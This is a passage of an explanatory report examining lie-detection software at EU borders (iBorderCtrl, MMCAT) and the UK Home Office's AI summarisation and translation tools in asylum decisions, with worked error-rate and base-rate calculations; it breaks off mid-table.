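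The American system AVATAR uses an on-screen interviewer and eye tracking. Its developers tested it on the southern border of the United States, and in 2012 they ran field experiments with border guards from several EU countries. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik write that little is known about the outcomes of these programmes or of the British trial. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had been funding research on deception detection at the University of Arizona since 2009, according to the blog article *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021).

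O'Shea and colleagues discuss a series of laboratory experiments with avatar interviewers, ending with an attempt to smuggle a mock bomb past one. They thought the experiments together suggested that an avatar could elicit cues to deception, but called the evidence limited. They write that in practice such systems tend to rely on the voice or on electrodermal activity (changes in how well the skin conducts electricity), and measure arousal as a stand-in for lying. *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (2016) reports an experiment in which some participants committed a mock crime before an on-screen agent interviewed everyone. The skin measurements confirmed arousal during the interviews, but arousal alone does not identify who was guilty.

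AVATAR's experiments also assigned participants to a "guilty" or an "innocent" condition, so the design tied lying to guilt. In asylum cases, a lie often doesn't mean that the claim for protection is false. An applicant may lie about the route to protect a relative who travelled the same way, and still face persecution at home.

### How iBorderCtrl scored an interview

The best-documented European attempt is iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about 4.5 million euros from the EU. Its 13 partners included universities, companies and the border authorities of Hungary, Latvia and Greece. They wanted to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders by having them register from home. The system combined document checks, face matching, palm scans and a risk assessment with a lie-detection module built on Silent Talker.

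A traveller would upload a passport image and then answer questions from an avatar in a border guard's uniform, while a webcam recorded the answers. The module worked in several steps:

1. Small neural networks find the head, the eyes and other objects in each frame of the video.
2. Further networks determine their state, for example whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed.
3. The software summarises the changes over one second, or 30 frames, as 38 numbers. They cover the eyes, the face, the angle of the head and a few other features.
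4. A final network turns the 38 numbers into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

The developers call the small changes in step 2 "micro-gestures", such as an eye going from fully open to half closed. Microexpressions, by contrast, are supposed to express an emotion. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that microexpressions can last as little as a twenty-fifth of a second and that researchers typically film them at 200 frames per second. At 30 frames per second, the shortest would appear in only one or two frames. That low a frame rate seriously limits the detection of microexpressions, but it is less of a problem for the slower movements of an eyelid or the head.

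The score for an answer is the average over all usable seconds:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the scores for individual seconds. The software labels an answer truthful if D is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if D is +0.05 or higher, and unknown if D is in between. For example, a four-second answer might have scores of +0.9, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1. Three of the four scores indicate truthfulness, but the average is +0.075, so the software labels the answer deceptive. The rule sets no minimum number of seconds, so the software can classify an answer from a single usable second.

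The team also planned for the avatar to change its attitude from question to question depending on how much deception the software detected. One false alarm could therefore lead to others. An honest traveller who got a sterner avatar after the second question might become more nervous, and the network might then classify the next answers as deceptive too.

### The laboratory test

To train the network, O'Shea and colleagues recorded 32 volunteers, 15 in an honest group and 17 in a group told to lie. Everyone packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered 13 questions about their identity, the suitcase and a friend or relative. The honest group used their real identities. The others received a false identity and a fictitious relative, and an assistant hid a forbidden item in a perfume box in their suitcase. The item was a test tube of a supposed biological agent, soap powder presented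 as drugs, or an agricultural product such as seeds, depending on the scenario. The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a researcher decided when to play the next question.

The team evaluated the network in two ways. First, they mixed the one-second segments from all participants and divided them into training, validation and test data. The best network correctly classified 96.6 percent of the truthful test segments and 96.8 percent of the deceptive ones. But each participant belonged to the same group throughout, even though the lying group also gave some truthful answers, according to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik. A network could therefore classify many segments correctly by recognising the person, for example by learning that someone with a certain way of blinking belonged to the lying group, without detecting any sign of lying.

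The segments also seem to have overlapped heavily. The 448 video clips yielded 86,586 one-second segments, or about 193 per clip. Without overlap, the average clip would have lasted more than three minutes, which is too long for answers to questions such as a person's family name. The software must have moved its one-second window forward by a small step each time, so many test segments would have been almost identical to segments in the training data. O'Shea and colleagues recognised the basic problem, explaining that the model had already been trained on material from the people it was classifying.

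For the second evaluation, they left out one honest and one lying participant, trained the network on the other 30, and tested it on the two new people. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. These were the percentages correct:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest participant | 100 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 72 | 100 | 38 | 80 | 75.6 |
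| Lying participant | 57 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 73.7 |

These averages are the only ones relevant to a border, where every traveller is new to the software. They are close to the 76 percent reported in the press. Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers* attributes that figure to an earlier version of the software. A project representative was confident of reaching 85 percent.

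Accuracy varied widely around these averages. The network was right about one liar 100 percent of the time and about another only 10 percent. If the nine results are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for liars runs from about 47 to 100 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. For honest people it runs from about 57 to 94 percent. The team wanted to show that the method worked better than chance, but these results support that only weakly.

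Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik think the network probably overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training participants. The more than 86,000 segments came from only 30 people in each run, fewer than the 38 numbers that describe each segment. They report that one of these numbers encodes the participant's gender, which is a particular problem because seven of the ten women were in the lying group. Labelling every woman a liar and every man honest would have been correct for 19 of the 32 participants, or 59 percent, without any information about their behaviour.

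The two groups also differed in ways other than lying. The liars had to remember an invented life story, and an assistant had interfered with their luggage. The network may have detected the effort of recalling newly learned facts. An honest traveller trying to remember a host's address might show the same effort. A real smuggler travelling under their own name would not.

O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged several of these weaknesses. They called the work a first stage, said they had too little training data, and warned that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might affect the results. They expected accuracy on new people to improve with a larger and more diverse group. It might, but only if people from different backgrounds show lying in similar enough ways that a network trained on some can detect it in others. The results of the nine runs differed widely, which gives little reason to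 assume that they do.

It is also unclear how the system compares with people. Minkin and Brandner argue that software for border guards should be more accurate than human experts, and cite a study in which trained parole officers were right 76.7 percent of the time. This is slightly better than Silent Talker and far better than the 54 percent for untrained people. But the officers and the software judged different people telling different lies, so a gap of two or three percentage points is weak evidence that the officers are better. A fair comparison would have border guards and the software judge the same interviews.

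### The pilots and a journalist's result

After the laboratory test, the project ran pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* reports on a journalist who tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four answers as false and gave her an overall score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer said the system had suggested further checks, but he didn't carry them out. The score appeared on the officer's tablet, but the journalist got her results only after making a formal request under data protection law.

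A single case can't establish an error rate, but this result is what one would expect from the laboratory test. If the software correctly classifies about three quarters of honest answers, it will wrongly flag an average of four in 16. If its errors were independent, only about one honest traveller in 90 would get through 16 questions without a false alarm. But the errors seem to cluster in certain people, so more travellers would have no answers flagged, while others would have many.

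The developers' main reply to such criticism is that the software only supported border guards. *i-BORDER Ctrl*, a description by KEMEA, the Greek research centre in the consortium, calls it a decision support system. The final report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, says the risk assessment supports the guard's decision. Biometric Update reported that officials would not use the software's judgments to refuse entry during the pilot. The journalist's experience is consistent with this, since the officer let her through without the suggested checks.

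This reply is convincing for the pilots, because participation was voluntary and the software apparently kept nobody out, but it is less convincing as an argument for regular use. An officer can recheck a suspicious passport but can't verify a score derived from tiny eye movements, and could only ignore the score or question the traveller further. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that, at the accuracy measured in the laboratory, most of the people flagged would be honest unless at least about one traveller in four lied.

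Official accounts of the pilots are hard to reconcile. In *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to a member of the European Parliament, the European Commission said that the trials had involved only project staff and that the project had not planned to pilot a working system. The final report describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries and two phases. Perhaps the Commission did not count a demonstration for a journalist as a trial, and "piloting" can mean tests with staff posing as travellers. In that case, the pilots did not test how the software treats real travellers.

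The final report says that the pilots "validated the basic concept" and produced promising results, but it gives no error rates. The Commission later conceded to Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, that the project had not evaluated what share of people the software classified as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about certain groups. Breyer reports this in *iBorderCtrl*, his account of the dispute. The question that the small laboratory test had left open therefore remained unresolved after the pilots.

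### The lawsuit over the project's documents

Breyer had asked the European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for the project's documents. In January 2019 the agency released some, with redactions, and withheld the rest to protect the partners' commercial interests. He sued in March 2019.

The EU's General Court decided the case, *Breyer v REA*, on 15 December 2021. According to the official summary by the Court of Justice of the EU, Breyer won on two points. The agency had failed to examine his request for documents on the project's authorisation, and it had withheld general information that did not depend on the system's specific design. But the agency could keep the partners' assessments of their own technology confidential, because Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in disclosure. By his account, these assessments covered the risk of false positives and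 false negatives in iBorderCtrl and the planned safeguards against them.

Breyer appealed, arguing among other things that the public had an interest in checking the scientific basis of a technology that it had paid for and that could affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 but corrected the General Court's reasoning on two points. DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains that EU institutions and member states can request project results for their own use, but that this does not replace public access. It also explains that a project's legal duty to respect fundamental rights does not prove that the project respects them, so the duty can't justify refusing access to documents that would allow someone to check. The errors did not change the outcome because the General Court had made both points only as additional arguments.

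Breyer announced the judgment under the heading *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. The heading is accurate for the many documents that the agency released, with considerable redactions, after the first judgment, but he lost the appeal itself.

While the case was pending, Breyer made the redacted parts of one document legible and published them. They showed that the consortium thought "deception detection" at borders would need a new legal basis and wanted to encourage such reforms by informing politicians, authorities and the public about its results. It also worried that public controversy could hamper the reforms. This plan fits poorly with the Commission's assurance that iBorderCtrl was only research, although researchers may argue for a change in the law and EU projects have to publicise their results. The General Court held that publishing the text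 did not affect Breyer's right to sue, but counted it against him when it divided the costs.

### The dispute over a Dutch tool

A related EU project, TRESSPASS, ran from June 2018 to November 2021 with 7.9 million euros in EU funding, according to AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS*. The Dutch research institute TNO and the company VicarVision developed the Multi-Modal Communication Analysis Tool (MMCAT) for the project. TNO's 2026 explanation, *Toelichting over MMCAT*, describes it as a research instrument that the project tested on volunteers.

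The tool attracted wider attention only in June 2026, when journalists asked about it as the EU's new asylum rules took effect. The Dutch politician Raquel García Hermida-Van Der Walle then asked the Commission about it. She described software that looks for blinking, hand movements, leaning forwards or backwards, and ways of laughing, to help border guards determine whether someone is telling the truth.

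Investico's *Verantwoording AI onderzoek grensbewaking*, the journalists' note on their methods, reports that TNO and VicarVision deny that MMCAT is a lie detector. The developers later called it an "Interview Support System". The earlier TRESSPASS project, by contrast, answered "Yes, in the general sense" to the question on its website of whether it was examining lie detectors, and added that the technology might help trained guards assess a traveller's sincerity.

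The developers' distinction has some merit. Software that reports a change in someone's behaviour claims less than software that reports a lie, and researchers can check the change on the video. But the new name leaves the guard to infer from the behaviour whether a traveller is lying, and that inference has the same problems with unreliable cues and innocent causes as Silent Talker.

Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible for migration, replied that "Funding research does not imply their deployment" and that the Commission had never funded projects "specifically developing" lie detectors for border checks (Bonini, 2026, *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*). The second claim is true of iBorderCtrl only in the narrow sense that deception detection was one of several components. Brunner added that the research had improved understanding of the technologies' reliability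 and limits, but his reply, as Bonini quotes it, includes no error rate.

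## Software that searches, translates and summarises what applicants say

Software that summarises an interview or translates a statement can affect whether officials believe an applicant, even though it does not itself judge the applicant's honesty. Officials assess credibility largely by comparing an applicant's statements with each other and with information about the applicant's country. A program that shortens, rewords or selects those texts changes what officials compare.

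### How a summary can create a contradiction

Suppose Hamid applies for asylum in Britain. In a short first interview he says that unknown armed men questioned him in Herat. In the main interview he adds, "One of them had my posts open on his phone. I took them for Taliban, but they never told us who they were." A program then summarises the fifty-page transcript and turns this passage into "Armed Taliban members questioned the applicant about his online posts."

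The program has dropped the qualifier that marked this as Hamid's guess. Hamid said the same thing both times, but an official who compares the summary with the first interview will find Taliban in the summary and unknown men in the interview, and may conclude that he changed his story to strengthen his claim. The summary is fluent and almost entirely correct, so only someone who checks that passage in the transcript will notice the error.

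A summary can also harm an applicant by leaving out the interviewer's questions. Britain's chief inspector of borders found that some interviewers had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not explored the main facts adequately (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). Someone reading the transcript can see why such an answer is short, but someone reading only the summary may just see an account that lacks detail, which counts against the applicant.

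Some errors favour the applicant. If Hamid really had changed his story, a summary might hide the change, and nobody would ask him about it. But according to an essay from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a polished summary can also flatten "the very texture that proves a claim". When a program arranges the fragments of a traumatic memory into a tidy story, it removes disorder that might make an official suspicious, along with odd details that might persuade the official to believe the applicant.

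These errors follow from how large language models write. A model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. If x stands for its instructions and the transcript together, the probability of a particular summary is

P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × P(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) × …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive words. The model has learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. In a transcript about an Afghan who criticised the Taliban, "questioned by the Taliban" is a very natural phrase, and the clumsier "questioned by men he took for Taliban" may be less probable. Nothing in this calculation ties a sentence in the summary to a line in the transcript. Many systems also choose among the likely words partly at random, so the same transcript can produce different summaries.

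Johari (2026) therefore distinguishes generative tools from retrieval tools. A retrieval tool brings up existing passages, which an official can check at a glance, while a generative tool reconstructs the testimony in new words without marking where they depart from the original. Retrieval isn't neutral either, because a program that retrieved only "I took them for Taliban" would quote Hamid accurately but omit the rest of his sentence.

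### The two British tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two generative AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. Transcripts can run to fifty pages or more, and the ministry wants to help officials get to know a case more quickly. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat assistant that answers officials' questions about a country by finding and summarising the relevant parts of the Home Office's country notes and its answers to earlier information requests.

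All asylum decision-makers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Alex Norris, the minister responsible until July 2026, stated in a written answer to parliament that ACS had become operational on 27 April (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026).

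The Home Office has publicly said only that the tools use a "Large Language Model". Open Rights Group identifies it as GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's cloud service. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a summariser's errors also depend on its instructions, which the Home Office has not published. Good results from a newer model elsewhere would therefore not show that ACS is accurate.

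### The pilots of 2024

The Home Office tested both tools between May and December 2024. The main source is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which gives these figures:

| | Case Summarisation | Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
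| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

The 23 minutes were a 32 percent saving in the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that since these are minutes of reading, the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This is a little too strong, because people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory of a case. But skipping pages saves time too. The participants logged their own times, and the published results don't show how much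 of each transcript they read, so the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

Technical specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it. They judged 9 percent of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution for a trial, but it meant that the pilot measured time saved, decision quality and users' confidence using only summaries that had passed the check. The pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary and has to spot the fault unaided.

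The ministry reports that 23 percent of users, or about six of the 26 who responded to the survey, were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. By the same calculation, about 20 felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 17 would have continued to use it, but only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information. The evaluators left out a second survey, which drew just six responses. These numbers are too small to support much, and users' confidence is a poor measure of accuracy because people who haven't read the original can't tell what a summary omits.

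Some users complained that the summary had no references to the transcript. The designers had left them out to keep the pilot technically simple. This was a poor choice, because a reference to the page where Hamid described the armed men would have let an official check the summary in seconds.

The Home Office also concluded that ACS had no effect on the quality of decisions. It based this on a spot check in which similar proportions of decisions from both groups met the standard. None of the reasons for failing a decision related to the tool. The Home Office did not publish the size of the spot check. If the check covered 50 decisions from each group and about half met the standard, it could have missed a real difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

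The quality system behind the spot check also has problems. Using the Home Office's records for the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54 percent of decisions were satisfactory. The Home Office calculated 62 percent, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers reviewed technical specialists' work, only 38 percent of the checks concerning decisions had a satisfactory result. The finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence that the tool is harmless, although it makes a large and obvious deterioration unlikely.

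The Home Office called the pilots small, said it had chosen the participating units for their availability, and recommended a full evaluation after deployment. When someone later requested more information about the evaluation of the pilots, the information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold it.

### Checks since the rollout

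Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, passing 139 and failing 45. There is no explanation for the other 19 in the published figures. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report on the full investigation, quotes the group's conclusion that 22 percent of the sample was unfit for use at the first stage and 15 percent at the second, "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9 percent.

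The comparison is not straightforward because specialists examined every summary in the pilot, but since the rollout they have checked only a small number, a method Open Rights Group calls dip sampling. These samples may not be random. The 22 percent figure would overstate the general failure rate if the specialists chose long or difficult interviews, and understate it if they chose whatever was easiest to check. The Home Office has refused to give details of how it tests the tools.

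The definition of failure also changed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Under the current rules, which Illingworth quotes from a freedom of information response, a summary fails if the specialists do not consider it useful for getting oriented in a case, or if it scores 2 or lower for "consistency", meaning factual agreement with the interview. The marking form's five criteria include relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score for relevance cannot make a summary fail.

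This could make the live test either stricter or more lenient than the pilot's. A summary that is accurate but useless now fails, a rule the pilot did not have. But a summary that leaves out the main threat against an applicant could pass if the rest is correct and the specialist still finds it useful. The summary of Hamid's interview might also pass, depending on whether the specialist is strict enough to lower its consistency score to 2 for its one factual error.

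If the sample was random, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 16 to 28 percent for the first-stage rate and 10 to 20 percent for the second-stage rate, both entirely above 9 percent. The second-stage rate is probably the fairer comparison, because a second reviewer had confirmed each of those failures. It remains uncertain whether ACS has become less accurate since the pilot. But the Home Office's own specialists found at least 30 unfit summaries among 203, and nobody now checks every summary before caseworkers receive it.

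The best-known figure from the investigation is that the Home Office checked only 0.3 percent of all summaries. This is an estimate, because the ministry has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. It assumes four months at the Home Office's average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 cases, of which the 203 checked summaries are 0.3 percent. But the tool went live on 27 April and had been in use for little more than three months by the end of July, which raises the share to about 0.4 percent. Some of the monthly cases may also not have involved a newly summarised interview. If ACS produced only 10,000 summaries, specialists checked 2 percent of them.

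A random sample of 203 gives almost the same precision for 70,000 summaries as for 10,000, so the small share checked is not in itself a reason to distrust the error rate. The small share matters because checking a summary protects only the applicant it concerns. If 15 percent of summaries are unfit and specialists check one in fifty or fewer, nearly all the unfit ones remain in use.

Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which according to Illingworth received seven reports in four months. Unless the sample was extremely unrepresentative, caseworkers must have received far more than seven faulty summaries, and either didn't notice the faults or didn't report them.

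### Illingworth's reconstruction

Because the Home Office would not publish the instructions it gives the model, Illingworth wrote a substitute based on the available documents. Illingworth then took the applicant's place in an asylum interview and had a model summarise it a hundred times to see how the summaries varied.

Repeating the test on one transcript is a good way to see how much a model's wording varies by chance. If Hamid's qualifier survives in 60 of 100 summaries, his chances depend partly on luck, and checking a single summary would not reveal this. The experiment can't establish how often ACS fails, because the real instructions might require the model to preserve expressions of doubt, or might set a different length, and either would change the results. One interview also can't represent the thousands that officials conduct through interpreters with people from many countries.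 The Home Office could run the same test with its own instructions and a varied set of old transcripts at very little cost.

### The Home Office's reply

The ministry's main answer is that neither tool can decide a claim. Norris told parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. Norris also pointed to specialist testing and the feedback inbox. In another answer, Norris said that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed and agreed the pilots' methods.

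If officials always read the full transcript carefully, they would find Hamid's qualifier, and most errors in a summary would do no harm. Reading the transcript is a safeguard, but the ministry has not shown how well it works. The monthly quality check covers whether the official considered the applicant's documents, but not the summary itself. The inspectors also found that the organisation was under severe time pressure. In their survey, 84 percent of decision-makers thought that senior managers prioritised quantity, and only 2 percent thought they prioritised quality.

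Lawyers instructed by Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that the Home Office's use of the tools was "likely to be unlawful", as The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reported. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. The Home Office does not specifically tell applicants that it has used AI on their claims.

Open Rights Group questions the efficiency gains too. Since April 2026, the average monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision has been 29 percent longer. The tools may not be the cause, because staff turnover is high and the backlog had fallen below 50,000 cases by November 2025, which may have left fewer cases ready for a decision. But a saving of 23 minutes is small compared with the weeks or months a case spends waiting,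 and nobody has yet shown that it helps applicants get an answer sooner.

### Summaries of country information

APS affects another credibility indicator, whether an applicant's account agrees with what is known about the country. Suppose a country note records few reports of the Taliban questioning visitors in Herat in early 2022, and adds that hardly any observers were working there. If APS includes the low number of reports but omits the lack of observers, Hamid's account will seem to conflict with the evidence. The country note already condenses other organisations' reports, so a fact can be lost at either of two stages before it reaches the official.

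APS is safer than ACS in one respect, because it gives references and officials are supposed to open the full note before relying on its answers. In the pilot, users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82 percent of their queries. In the survey, 79 percent were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately, and 5 percent (about two people) were not. Just over half wanted to keep using it.

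Later evidence is more mixed. Tuckett reported that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In the inspectors' survey of July 2025, 52 percent of the 138 decision-makers who gave an opinion agreed that the AI tools they had used provided accurate and relevant information, 15 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Only 40 percent of those with an opinion thought the tools had made them more productive, and 28 percent disagreed. Most of those who had used AI had used APS, but the answers also cover other programs. These answers are hard to reconcile with an average saving of 37 minutes per case, unless the pilot attracted unusually enthusiastic users or people had not yet learned to use the tool well.

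The inspectors found that some staff had also used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office forbids this. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. The best practical argument for providing a tested tool is that a caseworker who wants a summary and has no approved tool may turn to an unapproved one.

In April 2026, Norris described continuing checks of APS by specialists and the team that writes the country notes. By August, the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network. The Home Office logs the questions that officials ask, so it could still compare a sample of answers with the notes. This would be easier than checking ACS, because the country notes are public and contain no applicant's private story.

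### When applications resemble one another

Other programs compare an applicant's words with those of other applicants. The United States Department of Homeland Security has listed a system called Asylum Text Analytics in its public inventory of AI uses. The system scans the written narratives in asylum applications for shared language to find fraud by plagiarism. The Dutch immigration service's Case Matcher searches for earlier applications that resemble a new one. A caseworker can use it to treat similar cases consistently and to check whether an applicant has copied someone else's story.

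A simple way to measure similarity is to cut each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and compute

J = sequences found in both texts ÷ different sequences found in either text

Suppose two statements each contain 200 distinct sequences and share 50 of them. Together they contain 350 distinct sequences, so J is 50 ÷ 350, or about 14 percent. That would be remarkably high for two independently written stories. More recent programs convert texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so they can also match stories that use different words. This makes it harder to evade detection by paraphrasing, but the programs also flag more people who merely had similar experiences.

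Officials have good reason to look for copied stories. In 2012, federal prosecutors in New York took action against 30 lawyers, paralegals and interpreters who had helped clients obtain asylum fraudulently. NPR reported in *Thousands Could Be Deported As Government Targets Asylum Mills' Clients* (2018) that the authorities were reviewing the cases of more than 13,500 people who had won asylum with help from those firms or their associates. An officer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice that a firm has sold the same story dozens of times.

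Applicants' statements can be worded similarly for several innocent reasons. A lawyer who writes statements for many clients will reuse phrases, especially for the legally important points. An interpreter may translate different expressions in the same way, so that ten people who described their attackers differently all have "armed men in civilian clothes" in their statements. The questions on a form encourage similar answers. People who fled the same raid, prison or militia will describe the same events, and for them the resemblance supports the claim.

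To distinguish these explanations, an official has to look at what the texts share. If Hamid's statement and a stranger's both contain the sentence "I have a well-founded fear of persecution", the two applicants probably had the same lawyer or read the same website. If both say that men in Herat questioned them about online posts, the Taliban may have questioned many people. It would be much more suspicious if both said that an aunt hid their passport in a sack of rice. The official should then check who prepared and translated the two statements, which came first, and whether the applicants know each other, because a similarity score doesn't show any of this.

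Even copied passages don't prove that an applicant has nothing to fear. Some people with genuine claims buy a story because a smuggler or adviser tells them their own isn't good enough. A match is therefore strong evidence against the statement, but weaker evidence that the applicant isn't at risk.

### Errors in translation and transcription

Translation errors are particularly dangerous because they often look like inconsistencies in the applicant's account. Deck described one case in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023). An American court had rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's claim because her written application did not match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through an event alone, but the written statement suggested that others were with her. A human translator later discovered that an automatic translation tool had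 changed "I" to "we".

Bhuiyan reported another case in the Guardian's *Lost in AI translation* (2023). A woman describing abuse by her father had called him *mi jefe*, a colloquial Spanish term for a father. The software translated it literally as "my boss", and the authorities denied her claim. Both accounts came from people working with an organisation that provides human translators and so has an interest in such stories. They show that these errors happen and can decide a claim, but not how common they are. Translation software has improved considerably since then, though progress is likely to be slowest for languages and dialects with little written text to learn from.

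Some ambiguities would challenge any translator, such as the Persian pronoun that means both "he" and "she". If Hamid says that a relative warned him and "he or she" then drove him to the border, the software has to pick one. It may use "he" in one document and "she" in another, leading an official to think that Hamid can't remember who helped him. A human interpreter can ask Hamid which he meant. Interpreters also make mistakes, as with the calendar year in Hamid's earlier statement, but an applicant or lawyer who speaks both languages may notice at the time.

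Automatic transcription adds errors of its own. Developers usually report its quality as a word error rate:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose Hamid says, "I did not see the men again after I left Herat that spring", and the software leaves out "not". That is one error in 13 words, a rate of just under 8 percent, but it reverses the meaning. Leaving out "the" would give the same rate and do no harm. Software with a low error rate can therefore still make serious errors, and a useful test would count how many statements changed in meaning.

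Transcription programs can also invent text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's program Whisper and found that about 1 percent of audio segments produced transcripts with whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers who have aphasia, a language disorder, and the researchers linked it to longer pauses. Asylum applicants pause while they wait for an interpreter or struggle to talk about violence, so a test on fluent speakers could underestimate the problem. The researchers tested a 2023 version, and newer ones may do better.

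Errors at successive stages accumulate. Suppose an interpreter preserves a qualifier 95 percent of the time, a transcription program 95 percent and a summariser 90 percent. If their errors are independent, the official will see the qualifier in about 81 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90). Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) says that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. A summariser that works from an English transcript can't detect a mistranslation. It may also reword an odd sentence that would have made a human reader suspicious, so that it sounds normal.

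European authorities are likely to use more language software, including the platform that the EUAA plans. Machine translation is clearly useful for low-stakes tasks, such as telling an applicant the time of an appointment, and for identifying which of a hundred documents are worth sending to a human translator. If authorities use it for the interview itself, they would need to keep the original audio so that someone who speaks the language can check the exact words before an official treats a discrepancy as a contradiction.

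## What an error rate means for one applicant

A tool's accuracy is how often it is right about people whose origin the testers already know. An interviewer has only the tool's result, and to work out how likely it is that an applicant is lying, the interviewer also needs to know how common false claims are. An interviewer who knows that a tool is "85 percent accurate" may wrongly think that an applicant whom the tool contradicts is lying with 85 percent probability.

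### From accuracy to probability

The calculation uses four quantities:

- The hit rate, h, is the share of false claims that the tool contradicts.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of true claims that it contradicts.
- The base rate, b, is the share of false claims among the people tested.
- The likelihood ratio, h ÷ f, is how many times more often the tool contradicts a false claim than a true one.

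Bayes' rule combines them. The probability that a contradicted claim is false equals the share of all applicants who make a false claim and get a contradiction, divided by the share of all applicants who get a contradiction:

P(false | contradiction) = h × b ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a claim is false after a contradiction equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

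Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 950 state their origin truthfully and 50 do not, and the tool is right 85 percent of the time for both groups. These numbers are assumptions. The tool contradicts about 143 truthful people (15 percent of 950) and about 43 untruthful ones (85 percent of 50), so about 77 percent of the people it contradicts told the truth. The next table repeats the calculation with more false claims, and with a lie detector that is right 76 percent of the time.

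| Assumed accuracy | Assumed false claims | Truthful people contradicted | Untruthful people contradicted | Truthful share of those contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 143 | 43 | 77% |
| 85% | 20% | 120 | 170 | 41% |
| 76% | 5% | 228 | 38 | 86% |
| 76% | 20% | 192 | 152 | 56% |

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik made this calculation for iBorderCtrl, using its two laboratory rates. They also found that about 86 percent of the people flagged would be honest if 5 percent of travellers were lying, and 99.7 percent would be honest if one traveller in 1,000 were lying.

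A report that contradicts the applicant's claim is still evidence. In the first example, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, so the report raises the probability that the claim is false from 5 to 23 percent. A supporting report raises the probability that the claim is true by only 4 points, from 95 to 99 percent.

### Why a recognition rate is not enough

A dialect recogniser chooses among several labels, so its recognition rate is neither a hit rate nor one minus a false-alarm rate. To find those, an authority needs a table of which dialects the software confuses with which. Here is an invented one, with 100 speakers of each dialect:

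| Speaker's dialect | Labelled Levantine | Labelled Egyptian | Labelled Iraqi | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine | 88 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Egyptian | 4 | 92 | 1 | 3 |
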